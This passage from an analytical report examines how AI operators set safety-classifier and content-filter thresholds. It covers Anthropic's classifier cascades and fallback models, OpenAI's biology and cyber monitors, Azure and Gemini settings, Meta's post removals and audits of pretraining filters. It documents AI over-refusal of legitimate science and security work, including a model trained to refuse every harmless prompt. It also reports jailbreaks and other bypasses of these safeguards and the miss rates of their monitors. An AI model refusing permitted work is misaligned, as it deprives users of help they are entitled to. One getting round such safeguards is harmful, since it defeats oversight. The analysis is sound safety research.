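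The evidence on robustness is weaker than the number of attempts suggests. If the final system had been as weak as the first, testers would have found about four serious weaknesses in 198,000 attempts on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The bounties and some of the questions also changed between tests. Experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier cascade, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

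### How the two stages combine

The first stage of a cascade can tolerate many false positives because it escalates an exchange instead of refusing it. In the third system, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. The system therefore used about 1/3 + 0.1, or 0.43, times as much compute as running the second classifier on every exchange. The first stage accounted for 77% of that compute, so the obvious next step was to reduce its share.

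The final system uses a linear probe, which adds up numbers that the guarded model has already computed while writing and so needs almost no extra compute. For a month from December 2025, Anthropic ran the system as a shadow deployment, scoring live traffic without acting on the results. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system would have refused 0.05%. The second stage thus cleared more than 99% of what the probe flagged:

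5.5% × 0.9% ≈ 0.05%.

If the probe had refused requests directly at the same threshold, it would have refused about 110 times as many.

The 0.05% includes correct refusals, so the false positive rate must be slightly lower. The example detector from the theory section would miss 61% of harmful texts at that rate. Anthropic's system presumably separates harmful from harmless exchanges much better, but its miss rate can't be calculated because the paper doesn't give either stage's miss rate at the production settings. The closest figure is for the probe alone, which let through about 1.4% of roughly 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts at a threshold that refused 0.1% of WildChat. In production the probe escalates far more than 0.1% of exchanges, so it should miss fewer attempts.

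The second stage also doesn't simply overrule the first. For an escalated exchange, the system converts both scores to log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that the exchange is harmful, and combines them:

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier.

Suppose the system refuses when the final score reaches 3. If the probe's score is 2, the classifier's must be at least 4.2 for a refusal. If the probe's score is 5, the classifier's need only be 0.6. A high probe score can therefore lead to a refusal even when the classifier's score is low, which a plain cascade would not allow. Averaging helps most when the two make different mistakes, and the researchers found that the probe's scores agreed less with the exchange classifier's than two ordinary classifiers' scores did with each other.

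### A larger safety margin

Better classifiers don't always reduce refusals, because the harm from a miss can increase at the same time. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) introduced a model that the company considered much more useful to attackers than its predecessors. Anthropic released the model to a small group of approved organisations as Mythos 5, and put it on general sale behind stricter classifiers as Fable 5. The classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using one model's answers to train a competing one.

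Anthropic deliberately set these classifiers to block some requests that it expected to be harmless. It calls these requests the safety margin, and it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. This is consistent with the threshold rule when misses are much worse than false positives. If a miss is 49 times as bad as a false positive, the system should block any request with at least a 2% chance of being harmful.

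In *More details on Fable 5's cyber safeguards and our jailbreak framework*, Anthropic sorted cybersecurity requests into four groups. The classifiers aimed to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk dual uses, such as developing programs that exploit software flaws. They also blocked "a large fraction" of low-risk dual uses, such as scanning public systems or finding flaws that other models could find. The fourth group was benign requests, such as ordinary debugging, where Anthropic counts any block as a likely false positive. Anthropic blocks some scans of public websites on purpose, but a security engineer who requested one for legitimate work could still consider the block a false positive.

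The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. An attack that makes a request look slightly safer may only unlock material within the margin, which is probably harmless, so Anthropic treats such a bypass as minor. But the US government restricted the model for more than two weeks in June over one reported bypass, and Anthropic responded with another classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic did not publish how many extra false positives the new classifier caused in routine coding.

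Anthropic at first blocked almost everything in biology and chemistry. This made the classifier's task easier, because a biology question is easier to recognise than a dangerous one. Anthropic later defended the choice by comparing it with holding the whole model back for weeks or months. Compared with that delay, the block costs a biologist nothing and benefits everyone else. But the threshold rule uses a correct decision about the same question as its baseline, and by that measure a blocked biologist does lose something, so a narrower classifier is worth building.

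### How fallback changes the calculation

When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request in Anthropic's own apps, an older model answers it. At launch this was Claude Opus 4.8, and the company told users whenever a switch happened. (A separate safeguard against helping to build competing models was at first invisible to users, as Willison (2026) pointed out.)

A false positive does much less harm if the system falls back to a weaker model instead of refusing. In the theory section's example, where a miss was as bad as 1,000 refusals, the prompt filter's best threshold was 2.27, with 1.2% false positives and 23% misses. If a switch to a weaker model is a tenth as bad as a refusal, the best threshold falls to 1.50, false positives rise to 6.7%, and misses fall to 6.7%. Over a million prompts, the combined harm from both kinds of error falls from the equivalent of about 35,000 refusals to about 13,000.

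The loss from sending a blocked task to Opus 4.8 may be less than a tenth. According to figures collected in the thezvi blog post *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mythos 5 scored between 84% and 93% on ProgramBench, a programming test, and Opus 4.8 scored between 79% and 88%. Fable 5's classifiers blocked the tasks. A user whose task went to Opus 4.8 would have lost about five points, rather than the whole score, as with a refusal. The loss from using Opus 4.8 will be greater on the hardest work, where the newer model's lead is largest.

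*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI, explains that developers using Fable 5 through Anthropic's API received a refusal unless they had enabled fallback themselves. The same flag could therefore give one user a slightly worse answer and prevent another from completing the task at all, so a single threshold can't be right for both.

Fallback also makes a correct flag less useful. CyberScoop noted that Opus 4.8 still had impressive cybersecurity skills, so an attacker diverted to it could still get some help. A miss therefore adds only the harm that Fable 5 makes possible beyond what Opus 4.8 does. If Opus 4.8 provided a fifth of the dangerous help, the best threshold in the example would rise only slightly, from 1.50 to about 1.57. If it provided nearly all of that help, diverting the attacker would prevent very little harm.

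### Who bears the false positives

Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This can't be compared directly with the 0.05% from January, which counted single requests and covered fewer subjects. If a session has 20 requests and flags occur independently, a 5% session rate corresponds to about 0.26% of requests. The share of requests could be higher because flags probably cluster in sessions about sensitive subjects.

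An average across all users is also a poor guide to the rate in any one profession. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, recorded fallback on about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, most of them science questions. Evaluators reported that the model refused about 35% of the long tasks in Agents' Last Exam.

*Claude Fable 5*, by Vals AI, another testing company, explains that the model refused so many questions, especially about biology and cybersecurity, that the company let Opus 4.8 answer in its place. Vals AI then published a second set of scores that counted every refusal as a failure. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports both sets of scores.

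| Test | Opus 4.8 answers refused questions | Refusals count as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Vals Index, overall | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond | 93.18% | 55.56% |

The overall score fell by only 0.22 points, but the science score fell by almost 38. The science drop consists of questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 got right, so Fable 5 refused at least about 38% of the science test. Without the fallback, a chemist might have found the model close to useless, though someone using it for office work would have had little reason to complain.

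Most people rarely ask graduate-level science questions, so the refusal rate on GPQA Diamond shouldn't stand in for the rate among ordinary users. But the benchmark contains no requests for weapons, so it gives a good idea of how the classifiers affected harmless questions about advanced science. The fallback score looks better than it would on a harder test, because Opus 4.8 could answer most of these questions itself.

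### The August biology update

On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced that a retrained classifier had reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. The company had rewritten the classifier's constitution, with advice from outside experts, to describe harmless uses in more detail. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, which by then was Opus 5.

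The announcement's only statement about misses is that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content. This doesn't establish whether the reduction in false positives came from a higher threshold, a better detector, or both. Suppose the example detector starts with both error rates at 6.7%. Raising its threshold until false positives fall by 85%, to 1%, would raise misses to 25%. A better detector could make the same reduction without extra misses if the average scores of harmful and harmless texts were 3.8 points apart instead of 3. Anthropic's diagram shows a more lenient boundary, and its text describes a classifier that is better at subtle distinctions, so the company probably raised the threshold and improved the detector.

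A policy change could also explain some of the reduction. If the new constitution permits questions that the old one restricted, the classifier will flag fewer requests even if it is no more accurate. Anthropic's descriptions differ on what the 85% measures. In August, the figure referred to all biology-related fallbacks. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* applied it to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The second description excludes professional researchers, who may have seen much less improvement.

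### Fable 5.1 and 5.2

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and said that users of Claude Code, its programming tool, could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity classifiers. Part of the reduction came from letting the model look for software vulnerabilities, though not write exploits for them. Some requests that the classifiers correctly flagged under the old policy are now permitted, so the 60% figure reflects a change in policy as well as in accuracy.

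Customers had given Anthropic a commercial reason to act. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, who said that users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions. False positives therefore also cost Anthropic business, which it can see in its sales, unlike the harm from a miss.

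The new release also allows a direct measurement of the safeguards' effect on performance. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one model. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, even though an Opus model finished the tasks that the safeguards interrupted. Some of the five-point gap may be chance, but it suggests that fallback still noticeably lowers performance in software work.

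Biologists continued to get most of the refusals. LatchBio, which makes data-analysis software for biologists, ran Fable 5.1 10,552 times on its own tests on the day of release. The model refused every long task and answered only 7 of 100 on one benchmark. It never refused questions about animals commonly used in research, such as zebrafish and mice, but often refused to interpret human genomes, for example to explain how a person's genes affect their response to a drug.

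The timing of the refusals suggests that classifiers at different points in the pipeline caused them. On biosecurity questions, most refusals came almost immediately, which LatchBio attributes to a classifier that reads the prompt. On its other tests, most came after the model had started work, typically after about 1,900 tokens of output and four commands. A late false positive is worse for the user because the work already done may be lost. On one benchmark, the refusal rate was 49.3% with one software tool running the model and 16.8% with another, so an outsider's measurement may not apply to people who use a different tool.

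Anthropic does not use the same operating point for every user. Security and biology professionals can apply for versions with fewer restrictions. Vetting applicants lowers the expected share of harmful requests from those approved, and under the threshold rule a lower base rate justifies a more lenient filter. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 by November and can retune its classifiers at any time, so the September figures may no longer describe what users of the newest model experience.

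### What outsiders could check

Anyone with access to a model can send it harmless questions and count the refusals, as LatchBio and the benchmark companies did. Measuring misses is much harder, because an outsider needs dangerous questions, the expertise to judge the answers and permission to run the test. Even then, the outsider can't tell how many harmful requests get through in ordinary use.

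Anthropic says that two government institutes, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute, tested several versions of its classifiers before it deployed them on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. For Fable 5, the company reported that more than 1,000 hours of testing in a public bounty programme had produced no universal jailbreak, but that the UK institute had made progress towards one in a brief test. It also reported that CAISI considered the safeguards extraordinarily strong. These are the company's summaries of other people's findings, and they don't include a miss rate.

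People can also disagree about what counts as a miss. Soon after the launch, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted useful information from Fable 5 about explosives and other subjects. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that this was not a jailbreak, because a true jailbreak must bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help. Under that definition, an answer that the classifier should have blocked may not count as a jailbreak if the same information is easy to find elsewhere.

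Anthropic has published both kinds of error for one narrower classifier, which it developed with the US National Nuclear Security Administration. Anthropic reports that in a test on hundreds of synthetic prompts, the classifier detected 94.8% of queries about nuclear weapons, had no false positives, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were harmful, so perhaps a hundred or so were harmless. With no false positives among 100 harmless prompts, the true false positive rate could still be as high as about 3%, which would be far too high for live traffic.

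The best public indication of what gets past Fable 5's other defences comes from a check that runs after the model has answered. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic asks the model to judge each conversation it has just had. With a false positive rate of 1%, the model flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated potentially harmful, and 94% of the most urgent ones. A 1% rate would be high for a filter that refuses requests, but here a false positive only adds a conversation to a list for possible review. Both percentages measure agreement with another classifier, so harmful conversations that neither flagged don't count as misses. Zhang and colleagues also say that since June the method has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified, but they don't say how much of it the blocking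 classifiers should have stopped.

Some misses are unrelated to the threshold. During the 2025 tests, a programming error let testers read up to 128 more tokens after the answer classifier had flagged harmful content. Anthropic disclosed a larger gap in an August 2026 risk report. Its biological weapons classifiers had not run on some traffic from its contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* described this as the most serious item in the report. The published refusal rates could not have revealed the gap, because classifiers don't refuse any requests when they aren't running.

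## Disclosures: how OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta set their filters

OpenAI's system cards, the safety documents it releases with new models, mostly report the share of dangerous test material that its monitors catch, but not how often those monitors block ordinary users. Anthropic's disclosures have the opposite gap. Microsoft and Google publish the settings that developers can choose, and Meta has estimated how many of its post removals are mistakes.

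### A topic check, then a harm check

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web and operate a computer. Two classifiers screened all its traffic for help with biological weapons. A fast one checked whether a text was about biology. If it was, a slower reasoning model determined where it fell in OpenAI's policy on biological threats and whether the user could see it. The same cascade checked users' messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and its final answers.

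OpenAI set the topic classifier's threshold to catch at least 95% of biology-related content. On test material resembling live traffic, its recall was 96.0% and its precision 73.7%. About a quarter of what it escalated was therefore unrelated to biology, but a false positive at this stage only triggers a second check. If 2% of conversations concerned biology, the reasoning model would check about 2.6% of all conversations.

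The 96.0% measures how well the topic classifier recognises a subject, not harm. An attacker may use code words for a bacterium that a nursing student would name. The classifier could therefore miss more than 4% of deliberate misuse, and what it misses never reaches the reasoning model.

The reasoning model had a recall of 83.8% and a precision of 64.7% on a deliberately hard test, mostly borderline dual-use questions and jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version. OpenAI said it had prioritized recall over precision and that the system would sometimes block safe uses. The false positive rate is hard to work out because precision depends on the share of test examples that were harmful. A precision of 64.7% would mean a false positive rate of about 46% if half the examples were harmful, and about 11% if a fifth were. Neither figure would apply to ordinary biology questions, which should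 be much easier to judge.

A month later, OpenAI put the same two classifiers in front of GPT-5's reasoning models and republished the old error rates without new tests. The recall figures may carry over reasonably well, but the topic classifier's precision depends on how much of the traffic is about biology, and that share may differ between a general chatbot and an agent.

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight reasoning classifiers that read a developer's written policy and the text to be judged. In its announcement, OpenAI said its internal version was too slow to check everything, so it used smaller, faster classifiers to select the content that version would check. OpenAI also acknowledged that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still be more accurate than one that reasons from the policy.

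The 2024 Columbia Convening, whose proceedings François and colleagues published, advised using a larger classifier offline than in live use. OpenAI partly departs from this advice by running its large classifier live. It can do this because the small one clears most conversations first. OpenAI reserves the slowest checks, including human review, for accounts already under suspicion.

### What two checks catch together

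OpenAI later extended the design from biology to cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes GPT-5.4 Thinking, released in March, as the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for a high level of cyber capability. In April, OpenAI described GPT-5.5's second-stage cyber monitor as similar to gpt-oss-safeguard. It did not report the monitor's recall or precision in its account of those safeguards.

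OpenAI released figures for both subjects with GPT-5.6 in July. It tested the whole cascade on synthetic examples, conversations that its investigators wanted the system to catch, and borderline and high-risk cases from live traffic.

| Recall | Prompts | Answers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

The overall figures probably count a conversation as caught if the system flags either the prompt or the answer. They can't be averages, because they are higher than the figures for either check alone. If all three figures refer to the same conversations, the prompt check catches about half of the biology cases that the answer check misses, but only about one in 25 of the cybersecurity cases it misses. If the two checks' errors were independent, 5% of the cybersecurity cases would have escaped both, but 19.4% did. An operator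 who multiplied the two miss rates would underestimate the share of missed cybersecurity cases almost fourfold.

Correlated errors also affect OpenAI's argument that a single dangerous answer getting through is less worrying because a real attack would need many. If an attack needed five answers, and each had an independent 19.4% chance of getting past the filter, all five would get through only about 0.03% of the time. But a universal jailbreak can get every answer through in the same way, so the chances aren't always independent. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards in every round of testing, often within hours, though it could see the monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of the policy, which an ordinary attacker can't.

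OpenAI also reported that the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models, blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models. Better detection can't explain the whole increase. If a system now catches 81% of a fixed kind of activity, a tenfold increase would mean it previously caught only about 8%, yet OpenAI found its reasoning monitor about as good as GPT-5.5's. A broader definition of what to block, more false positives or more attacks could each account for some of the increase. OpenAI acknowledged the friction for harmless users and let them retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. This is much like Anthropic's fallback, except that the user has to ask for it. OpenAI kept the same safeguards for the GPT-5.6 versions it released in August.

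### Holding, pausing or interrupting an answer

How much good a monitor does depends partly on when the user sees the text. With GPT-5, OpenAI could withhold an answer from a flagged API user until the monitor had cleared it. In other cases, the monitor ran while the model wrote and could interrupt it, so most people got their answers at normal speed. With ChatGPT agent, OpenAI warned that forbidden details might briefly appear in the summary of the agent's reasoning even when the system blocked the final answer, but it thought these summaries were unlikely to contain enough detail to be dangerous.

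With GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI added classifiers that read the model's internal activity, as Anthropic's probe does. If they detect signs that a harmful passage is coming, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while a separate check determines whether it should resume. A false positive therefore causes only a short pause.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI kept this system and added a monitor for actions by the model itself that its user didn't authorise, such as deleting files. The monitor runs alongside the model's work without delaying it. OpenAI set the monitor's thresholds conservatively but warns that harmful actions can still happen before it intervenes.

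### Refusals trained into the model

Live monitors add to the model's own learned refusals. OpenAI tests these refusals with the monitors off, and for biology it publishes both kinds of error. The table converts its scores into error rates. The benign prompts come from low-risk but advanced biology, so they are harder than most people's questions.

| Model | Unsafe answers, severe prompts | Unsafe answers, dual-use prompts | Benign prompts refused |
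|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 10.0% | 7.9% | 15.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 3.9% | 4.5% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.2% | 7.4% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.7% | 8.9% | 1.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.2% | 3.0% | 2.2% |

From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, unsafe answers fell and needless refusals doubled, as a lower threshold would cause. GPT-5.6 moved the other way from GPT-5.5, giving 15 more unsafe answers per thousand severe requests and refusing 72 fewer benign requests per thousand. That is a reasonable tradeoff if the monitors catch most of the extra unsafe answers. Astra's unsafe answers fell sharply while its refusals rose by only about one point, so it seems to have become better at telling the two kinds of prompt apart.

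OpenAI trains these refusals separately from its classifiers so that the two make different mistakes. This avoids the problem with using one classifier both as a reward and as a live filter. OpenAI doesn't report how well the separation works, which would require measuring how often the classifiers miss the answers that the model gets wrong.

Astra also has more than one operating point. For accounts that OpenAI considers risky, the model refuses most dual-use cyber requests that it would normally answer. Approved security organisations get a looser version called Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's tests, this version raised Astra's completion rate from 2.4% to 92% on tasks that involved writing programs to prove a software flaw is exploitable. On simulated attacks on a client's systems, the rate rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. These figures are a rare measure of how much the default settings hinder a legitimate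 specialist. The different settings fit the threshold rule, as do Anthropic's versions for vetted professionals. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists several newer documents, including one for a model called GPT-6 Cyber, so the September settings may already be out of date.

### A pretraining filter from an earlier model

None of the live monitors protects a model that people can download. OpenAI released two such models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. According to their model card, OpenAI reused the filters it had built for GPT-4o to remove harmful text, especially text containing hazardous biosecurity knowledge, from the pretraining data.

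Reusing a filter takes little work, and the web pages it has to classify are much the same for both models. But a miss is worse in gpt-oss because its weights are public, so the filter should have been stricter for that model unless it was already strict enough. The card doesn't give the threshold, the share of text removed or either error rate, so we can't tell whether it was.

Instead, OpenAI tested the finished model by fine-tuning gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. It concluded that the fine-tuned model still fell short of what OpenAI calls High capability. This test is better evidence about the released model than a filter's score would be, but it can't show how much the filter contributed.

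Other developers of open-weight models also depend on refusals that a user can train away. According to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests in testing and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones.

### Severity at Microsoft, probability at Google

Microsoft and Google sell models to other companies and let those companies set part of the filter. Azure OpenAI is Microsoft's service for running OpenAI's models. According to its documentation in late 2025, the service rated prompts and answers as safe, low, medium or high in severity for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. By default it blocked anything rated medium or high. Developers could choose to block low-severity content too, or to block only high-severity content, and could set prompts and answers separately. They needed Microsoft's approval to switch the filters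 off.

In theory, prompts and answers should have different thresholds when the system can generate a new answer to replace a flagged one. But Azure simply returned an error for a flagged prompt and cut off a flagged answer, so a false positive was about as bad in either place. That makes it easier to defend using the same default threshold for both.

The Gemini API, Google's equivalent for its own models, used similar-sounding categories, but they were based on how likely a text was to be unsafe, regardless of how severe the harm would be. Developers could set the threshold for blocking at low, medium or high probability. In late 2025, these adjustable filters were off by default for Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3, whereas some older models had blocked medium probability and above by default. Protections against a few harms, such as endangering children, were always on.

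The threshold rule needs both the probability of harm and its severity. Suppose one text has a 5% chance of causing harm as bad as 1,000 wrongful refusals, and another is 90% likely to be an insult about as bad as one wrongful refusal. The expected harm is equivalent to 50 wrongful refusals for the first text and 0.9 for the second. A filter that blocks only highly probable harm stops the insult and passes the far more dangerous text. A severity setting avoids that mistake only if the classifier rates a text by the worst thing it might plausibly be. Developers using Google's filters can partly compensate by choosing a stricter setting for dangerous content than for harassment.

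Few settings also mean few operating points. François and colleagues note that the Azure API doesn't return probability scores, so developers can't calculate how precision changes with recall across all thresholds. They can test the available settings on their own labelled examples, but they can't find out whether a threshold between two settings would suit their users better.

Azure normally held back each portion of an answer until the filter had checked it, but it also offered an asynchronous mode that showed users every word immediately. In that mode, the filter's warning could arrive about 1,000 characters after the offending passage. That is around 170 English words, enough for a short set of instructions. Microsoft told developers that the mode gave up some safety for speed. It suits insults better than dangerous instructions, because an insult does only a little more harm if it stays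 on the screen for another second.

### Meta's decision to remove fewer posts

Meta is unusual in having announced a change to the operating point of the classifiers that remove posts. In *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes* (January 2025), its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, wrote that Facebook and Instagram had removed millions of items a day in December 2024. This was less than 1% of everything posted, but Meta thought that one or two in ten removals might have been mistakes. Meta would now require much more confidence before removing a post automatically. Automated searches would concentrate on illegal and severe material, such as terrorism and child exploitation. For less severe violations, Meta would wait until somebody reported the post.

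Meta's estimate implies a precision of 80% to 90% and a false positive rate of at most about 0.2%. Even at that rate, a platform that removes millions of posts a day removes hundreds of thousands of them by mistake.

In its report for the first quarter of 2025, Meta said that mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half since the previous quarter. Over the same period, violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% of views on Facebook to about 0.09%, and bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%. Meta attributed the first increase partly to its efforts to reduce mistakes. Fewer mistakes and more harmful content are what theory predicts for a higher threshold, though more people were also posting such material.

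The number of mistakes also falls when a company removes fewer posts, even if its classifiers are no more accurate. Precision, the share of removals that were correct, is a better test. For the third quarter of 2025, Meta put it at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. The December 2024 estimate of 80% to 90% was too rough to show how much, if at all, precision had improved.

Violations are rare in both posts and chatbot conversations, and appeals are useful in both settings. A user whose post is removed can ask for it back, and each successful appeal gives the company a labelled mistake. When a chatbot refuses a question, the user can complain or retry on a weaker model, but retrying doesn't show whether the refusal was wrong.

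Meta and a chatbot operator differ in what they can do once harmful material gets through. Other people can see a bad post and report it, so Meta can leave minor violations alone until they do. Meta can also remove a post before most of its potential audience has seen it, and restore one that it removed by mistake. A dangerous answer in a private chat has only one reader, so nobody else can report it, and removing it after that person has read it is too late. A chatbot operator who copied Meta's higher threshold for severe material would therefore lack the second chance Meta has to catch what its filter missed.

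### The published figures side by side

The error rates below come from different tests and policies, so they can't rank the companies.

| Operator and date | Placement | Action on a flag | Published error rates | Missing from the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, gpt-oss, August 2025 | Pretraining | Removes the text | None | Threshold, share removed, both error rates |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Training | Model refuses or gives a safe answer | Biology: 0.2% unsafe on severe prompts, 2.2% of benign prompts refused | Rates in ordinary traffic |
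| OpenAI, GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Prompt and answer | Blocks the text; user can retry on a weaker model | Misses: 5.2% in biology, 19.4% in cybersecurity | Precision, share of traffic blocked |
| Anthropic, January 2026 | Prompt and answer together | Refuses | 0.05% of traffic flagged, rightly or wrongly | Miss rate at the live settings |
| Microsoft, Azure OpenAI, late 2025 | Prompt and answer | Returns an error or cuts off the answer | None with the settings | Both error rates at each severity level |
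| Google, Gemini API, late 2025 | Prompt and answer | Blocks the text if the developer turns the filter on | None with the settings | Both error rates at each probability level |
| Meta, 2025 | Published posts | Removes the post; author can appeal | Wrong removals: under 10% on Facebook, under 13% on Instagram | Share of violating posts missed |

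## Case reports: how errors at each placement came to light

Few operators publish both error rates, so outsiders mostly learn about a filter's mistakes from individual failures. Some come to light much sooner than others. Independent researchers documented the errors in one famous pretraining corpus two years after the crawl that supplied its text, while researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's live classifiers within three days of its release.

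### A word list that removed more than obscenity

The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, is a collection of English web pages, crawled in April 2019, that Google used to train language models such as T5. C4's creators deleted every page that contained any word from a public list of obscene terms, originally compiled to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. The list works as a very crude harm classifier, though it has no score or threshold.

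*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version made without the blocklist. The blocklist had removed about 30 million of 395 million pages (8%), but 21% of the text. The removed pages were therefore about three times as long as the others on average, probably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word.

The auditors sorted 100,000 deleted pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others concerned science, medicine, law or politics. In a sample of deleted pages that the auditors read, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several were about same-sex relationships, including marriage.

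The blocklist deleted 42% of pages in African-American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% in white-aligned English. The nearly sevenfold difference between the highest and lowest rates is hard to dismiss, even though these aren't false positive rates and some of the deleted pages may really have been obscene. The auditors also identified dialects with a model trained on tweets, which may be less reliable on web pages.

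Outsiders could find these false positives because C4's creators had published their scripts, although running them cost thousands of dollars. Dodge and colleagues released a copy of the corpus without the blocklist, so later developers could avoid the problem cheaply, but this didn't fix the models Google had already trained. They predicted that models trained on the filtered corpus would do worse on text by and about minorities, but did not test this. Welbl and colleagues found that kind of damage in experiments with a different filter.

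### An image filter that changed the balance of the sexes

OpenAI discovered a similar problem in its own filter by training one model with it and one without. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) describes how the company removed violent and sexual images from the training data of an image generator. OpenAI chose a threshold that would catch nearly all of them, reasoning that it could teach a model something new later but would struggle to make it forget. The filter removed about 5% of the images, and most of those it removed broke no rule.

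The filtered model produced less explicit content, as intended. But when the researchers asked for "a ceo", the unfiltered model drew more men than women, while the filtered one drew almost only men. They then counted words in the image captions, which took a few minutes, and found that filtering had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and "man" by 6%. OpenAI suspected that the original images showed women in sexual contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers might also be biased.

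If the two words had been equally common before, "woman" would still have made up 48% of their combined uses afterwards. A shift that small across the whole collection gives a developer little reason to expect a much larger change on one prompt, so the developer has to test particular prompts as well as check overall counts.

The company repaired the balance without restoring any images. It trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the filtered or the unfiltered collection, and gave each remaining image the training weight

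P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image).

An image with an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered collection gets a weight of 0.8/0.2, or 4, so it counts four times in training. These weights brought the frequencies of both words to within about 1% of their original values, and fine-tuning with them made the filtered model behave much more like the unfiltered one. The fix required a small classifier and some fine-tuning, though finding the problem had required two trained models. Reweighting can't help if the filter has removed every example of something.

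OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* says that people who tried an early version also flagged biased images, which helped the company develop a fix that acts on prompts such as "firefighter". The fix addressed bias whether or not the filter had caused it.

For DALL·E 3, OpenAI loosened its broad training-data filters and added narrower ones for the worst material, such as graphic sexualisation. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) says this enlarged the training set and reduced the bias against images of women. OpenAI calls the change a lower threshold, but letting more images through means raising the threshold on a harm score.

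### What harm filters remove now

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran seven filters on web pages from August 2024 and counted how many mentions of real people each one removed. Five of the filters target harmful language. The table shows four of those five, with figures for people the researchers classed as Western.

| Filter | Mentions of men removed | Mentions of women removed |
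|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 4.2% |
| FastText classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| Profanity-check | 0.21% | 0.89% |
| Perspective, at a threshold of 0.8 | 0.11% | 0.13% |

All four filters removed women more often than men, but the gap was tiny for Perspective and more than fourfold for profanity-check. The fifth filter, a list of hate-speech terms, affected women from formerly colonised countries and minorities most. One of its five most frequent matches was "married to".

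The filters also differed in what they flagged as harmful. Profanity-check flagged only 36% of the sentences that the FastText classifier flagged. A developer who switches filters may therefore change which people and subjects disappear from the data, even if the amount of deleted text stays the same.

Some of the removals were probably correct, since the Western women whom the filters removed most often were pornographic actors. The study doesn't estimate how many of the deleted sentences were harmless, and it covers only people notable enough to appear in Wikidata, a public database. Its figures show unequal removal, which could come from biased classifiers, web pages that sexualise women, or both.

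Few outsiders could now repeat the C4 audit on a leading model's data. Stranisci and Hardmeier read 55 technical reports on language models and found that recent ones tend to describe filtering in general terms or not at all, and that most developers don't release the code or the filtered text.

### A reward that taught a model to refuse

There are fewer public records of errors in rewards. The clearest case is still Mu and colleagues' experiment, in which flawed safety data led a model to refuse every harmless test prompt. The researchers caught the mistake and fixed it with a second training run, so we can learn little from it about how long a milder error might persist in a released model.

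Over-refusal does rise and fall in released models. GPT-5.4, for example, temporarily refused more benign biology prompts. An overly strict reward could explain the rise, but so could different practice prompts or example answers, and the published scores aren't enough to tell which. The blogger thezvi argues that developers often don't know what their training has inhibited. If so, even the developers don't know what caused some of these errors.

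### An output filter with the wrong labels

OpenAI found a fault in DALL·E 3's output filter before launch. To train a classifier that recognises sexual images, the company had used a text classifier to label prompts as safe or unsafe, then given each image its prompt's label. The developers noticed that prompts labelled unsafe could produce safe images, so the image classifier's training data contained false positives.

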